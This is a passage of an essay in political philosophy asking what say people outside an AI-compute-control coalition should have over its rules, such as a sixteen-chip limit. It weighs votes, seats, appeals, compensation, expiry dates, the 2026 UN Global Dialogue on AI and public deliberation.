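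Non-parties have almost no say under the draft treaty. They can't vote in the conference or propose amendments, though the council may ask them for information about a suspected site. The draft also protects whistleblowers who report dangerous AI activity, and nothing in its wording excludes people from outside the treaty. The engineer could therefore report a neighboring company under these protections, but she couldn't appeal if the agency's members shut down her own cluster.

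The draft treaty has no article on how a state joins after the treaty has begun, which complicates the obvious reply that her country should join. The treaty would last indefinitely, and amending its main text would require every party's acceptance, so a latecomer would find it very hard to change. The numerical limits would be easier to change, since a majority of the council could raise the sixteen-chip limit.

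Under the agreement Scher and colleagues propose, even the parties would have very little say unless they sat on its council. The council's two initial members, the United States and China, would have to agree on every new measure, and each could veto the technical staff's decisions. They could invite other parties to join a debate and see secret information, but not to vote. Scher and colleagues argue that an agreement is easier to adapt when few states have to approve changes.

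They also suggest a role for Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips but whose status China disputes. Taiwan is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it says it is bound by the treaty's principles, and it admits international inspectors under a separate agreement. It could accept AI rules and inspections in the same way. Taiwan would then have consented to the rules without helping to make them, which may be the best arrangement available for a government that members would refuse to seat.

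A coalition could also reserve a few council seats for people from non-member countries. This need not slow its decisions. Under the draft on the book's website, the director could tighten a limit immediately for up to thirty days if waiting would be dangerous, and the council would spend at most a day seeking consensus before voting on whether to keep the change. Secrecy is a stronger objection than delay, because the council would discuss intelligence about hidden data centres, and each extra member could leak it. The coalition could address this by letting those members vote on general rules but not see the evidence about particular sites.

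### A say in the right place

A seat on the council might still do little for the resident who lost her electricity, and Macdonald's theory in *The All-Affected Principle and Global Political Legitimacy* (2024) explains why. Macdonald starts from the institutions that already govern something, which may be states, companies, charities or loose networks of all three, and argues that people should have different kinds of say in different institutions. Most democratic theorists instead look for one body that makes the decisions and ask who should vote in it.

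Macdonald's main example is land disputes between palm-oil companies and the communities around their plantations. The outcome of these disputes depends on the company, local and national officials, an ombudsman linked to the World Bank, and an industry roundtable that sets standards. Macdonald thinks that company consultations often achieve little more than good publicity, since companies can't or won't serve most of the interests of the people they consult. The villagers may therefore gain more from a body that has the expertise to set standards, or from a new one that they build with their allies, than from a seat inside the company that is harming them.

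On this view, being affected gives someone a claim to be included only in institutions that can substantially advance her interests. So the resident needs a say in whatever body decides how to disconnect a data centre safely and who pays if the disconnection goes wrong. The patient needs access to the office that grants medical exemptions. The engineer could do the most good among the technical staff who propose the chip limit, because she knows what people use forty chips for. The dissident would want someone to supervise what the coalition does with the information it collects in her country.

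Macdonald's principle is a sensible guide to where a say would be useful, but a coalition could abuse it. If its founders designed it to serve only members, they could say that it had no capacity to advance outsiders' interests, so outsiders had no claim to inclusion. Macdonald accepts that her principle may leave unjust institutions in place. She answers that she is asking which institutions deserve support in the world as it is, and that people may reform them or build new ones. This answer offers outsiders little if the coalition has the chips and nobody else can build an alternative.

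Macdonald also thinks people take part in governing even when they never vote or speak. They comply, delay or evade, and they give or withhold money, which over time shapes what an institution can do. An AI-enforced order would remove much of this informal influence, because people can't delay or evade compliance when a chip won't start without it. If Macdonald is right that such behaviour is political participation, automated enforcement takes some participation away from outsiders and strengthens their claim to a formal say in its place.

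In her chapter in *Taming Economic Power* (2024), Carol Gould describes increasing degrees of say that outsiders could have. Decision-makers could take them into account, hear from them directly, or give them full rights of participation in proportion to how much the decision affects them and, in some cases, equal rights. She thinks anyone whose basic human rights a decision seriously threatens should have some democratic input, and that it isn't enough for powerful institutions to imagine what these people need.

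The patient seems to meet this test, since her health depends on the ban. The engineer may not, because access to forty chips is not a basic human right. But the people downstream could drown without her flood forecasts, so Gould's test may give them a better claim than the engineer has, although the coalition has never told them to do anything.

Outsiders could also vote on only some questions. Goodin, in *Subjection, Interaction, Power, and Domination*, points out that federal systems divide powers this way, and suggests giving distant people a vote on the kinds of law that systematically affect them. Outsiders could then help set the chip limit without gaining influence over the members' taxes or schools.

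### Appeals, compensation, open membership and expiry dates

The table compares what each option would do for four outsiders.

| Option | Patient | Engineer | Resident | Dissident | Cost in speed or secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal vote | A tiny share of a decision on the ban | A tiny share of a decision on the limit | Little, because the vote comes before the accident | Little, if her government counts the votes | Months of delay |
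| Vote weighted by stakes | More weight than most members | More weight than most members | Very little, since her risk beforehand is small | More weight, but the same doubts about the count | Months of delay, plus time to measure stakes |
| Seats for representatives | Someone to argue for medical exemptions | Someone to argue for a higher limit | Someone to demand safer shutdowns | A voice, unless her ruler fills the seat | Slightly slower meetings and more possible leaks |
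| Right to challenge | A review if the coalition refuses an exemption | A chance to get her chips back | A finding that the coalition was at fault | A check on monitoring, if she can complain safely | Little delay if review comes afterwards, but reviewers must see secrets |
| Compensation | Nothing, unless it covers refused sales | The extra cost of renting computing power | Payment for her losses | Nothing, unless she can prove that monitoring harmed her | Little delay, but claims may reveal which sites the coalition hit |
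| Open accession | Chips, if her government joins | A share in later decisions, if her government joins | A government that can complain for her | Whatever her ruler has to concede in order to join | Slower decisions as membership grows |
| Expiry date | A fresh decision on the ban | A fresh decision on the limit | Nothing for harm already done | A risk of losing her protection | Regular debates, and a date that violators can wait for |

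Outsiders could have a say in the sixteen-chip limit without delaying the response to an emergency, because the limit is a general rule that the coalition would probably spend months choosing anyway. The coalition can't consult the world before shutting down a laboratory that is about to release something deadly, but outsiders would need someone to check afterwards whether the shutdown was justified.

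Even a body as powerful and secretive as the UN Security Council can let people challenge its decisions. In 2001 it put Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on a list of people suspected of supporting al-Qaeda, and states froze his assets. He couldn't see the evidence or go before a court at the UN. In 2008 the European Court of Justice struck down the European Union's measure against him because it had denied him a fair hearing. The following year the Council created an ombudsperson's office to review requests for removal from the list. Since 2011, the ombudsperson's recommendation to remove a name has taken effect unless every member of the sanctions committee objects or the Council itself decides to keep the name. The Council removed Kadi from the list in 2012.

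Kadi eventually got his money back, even though he had no vote on the Council. An engineer whose chips the coalition had disabled would probably prefer a remedy like Kadi's to one vote among 8.2 billion. But Kadi waited eleven years, and the ombudsperson serves only one of the Council's sanctions lists and depends on governments to share their secret evidence. An AI coalition would need a much faster process. It could also let outsiders use its members' courts, one of the forms of inclusion that Macdonald suggests states could offer.

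A challenge of this kind can't fix a bad rule. If the engineer appealed and the reviewers confirmed that she had forty chips and the limit was sixteen, she would lose. To change the limit, she or someone like her would need a part in setting it. The table's other options wouldn't give her one either. Nozick's argument for compensating harmless people supports paying her, and the escrow fund that Buchanan and Keohane proposed would make payment more likely, but neither would give her any control over what the coalition did next.

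An expiry date would at least force the coalition to decide again. The order could lapse after two years unless members renewed it, and they could be required to publish every shutdown and hear from the people affected before renewing. That would make mistakes harder to ignore. But the coalition could keep renewing the order. In 2004 the Security Council set up a committee to oversee Resolution 1540 for two years, and repeated renewals have extended its term to 2032. The danger may have justified each renewal, but people outside the Council gained no greater say in the decision.

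### What the UN's AI dialogue had done by late 2026

The United Nations now has a forum in which nearly every government can talk about AI. The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. According to EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), it drew more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states and was the first universal forum on AI with a General Assembly mandate. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said it gave every country "a seat at the table", as IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026) reports. But the dialogue has no power to make rules, so it binds nobody.

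The dialogue did show what some outsiders want. EJIL: Talk! found that the statement of the Group of 77 and China, which speaks for most developing countries, didn't mention human rights, while those of the European Union, Australia and Uruguay all did. Governments agreed most often about access to AI technology. Their statements contained very little about where states should deal with AI as a threat to peace or security. According to Donmez (2026), in *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm*, Guterres had in any case described the dialogue as being about civilian AI, so much of a security order would fall outside it.

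The UN had spent six months collecting opinions beforehand, at regional and online meetings and through more than 1,500 written submissions. EIN Presswire's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026) reports that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building (help for countries to develop and manage AI) first. Most other groups ranked safety first. People chose whether to send a submission, so the submissions weren't a representative sample of humanity's views. Even so, a coalition that asked only governments what outsiders wanted would hear mostly about access to chips, and might underestimate how much those governments' citizens care about safety.

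Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*, reports that Annalena Baerbock, president of the General Assembly, was asked how the UN could give poorer countries real power and not just "a performative seat at the table". She said that agreement among 193 states was "almost impossible". She also said, while discussing the protection of children, that countries acting together needn't wait for everyone else. Supporters of a coalition could quote both remarks, which are good reasons to act before the whole world agrees but don't show that countries outside the agreement have to obey it.

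The dialogue will meet again in New York in May 2027. A separate UN commission on AI, which began work the same week as the Geneva meeting, has more than forty members, including heads of state and executives from Nvidia, Amazon and Microsoft. According to Stokel-Walker, critics complained that the commission left out academics and civil society. One said that civil society groups on the ground are often the quickest to hear from people affected by AI.

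### Asking people directly

A coalition could ask the public directly instead of going through governments. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, choosing samples to resemble each country's population. They found that 70% thought AI needed regulation and only 43% thought existing laws were adequate.

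Those figures suggest that outsiders wouldn't object to AI rules as such. But people who want AI rules could still oppose a sixteen-chip limit, or foreign democracies enforcing one remotely, and the figures don't measure opinion on either.

Longer discussions can address harder questions. In October 2023 Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran a forum for the technology company Meta with 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. They answered a questionnaire, read a balanced briefing, talked in small groups online, questioned experts and answered the questionnaire again. Majorities in all four countries thought it acceptable for a chatbot to seem human as long as users knew what it was. The method lets people learn about a subject before they judge it, which would be valuable for something as unfamiliar as computing limits. But Meta chose the topic and was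 free to ignore the answers.

The Stanford lab helped found a Global Coalition for Inclusive AI in February 2025. Democracy Without Borders' *Coalition launched at AI Summit to advance citizens’ perspectives* (2025) describes its purpose as closing the gap between such discussions and the places where people make decisions about AI. That gap is the main reason consulting outsiders is not the same as being authorised by them.

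Suppose a survey of a thousand people finds that 90% would want a certain operation after a car crash. A surgeon could use this to guess what an unconscious patient would want, but it doesn't let him operate on a patient who is awake and hasn't agreed. Surveys of outsiders could likewise help the coalition when it had no time to ask them, but it has had time to ask the engineer, so a survey can't replace the engineer's consent.

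One way to tell whether outsiders have a say or are only being consulted is to ask what would happen if they said no. If 70% of them opposed the sixteen-chip limit and the coalition kept it anyway, it would only have consulted them. The coalition could instead promise to follow the majority, or let an assembly of outsiders drawn by lot choose the number. The limit would then be partly the outsiders' own decision, and the engineer would find it much harder to dismiss as a foreign command. But she never agreed to let a thousand strangers choose for her, and they would never need her vote, as the members of her own parliament do.
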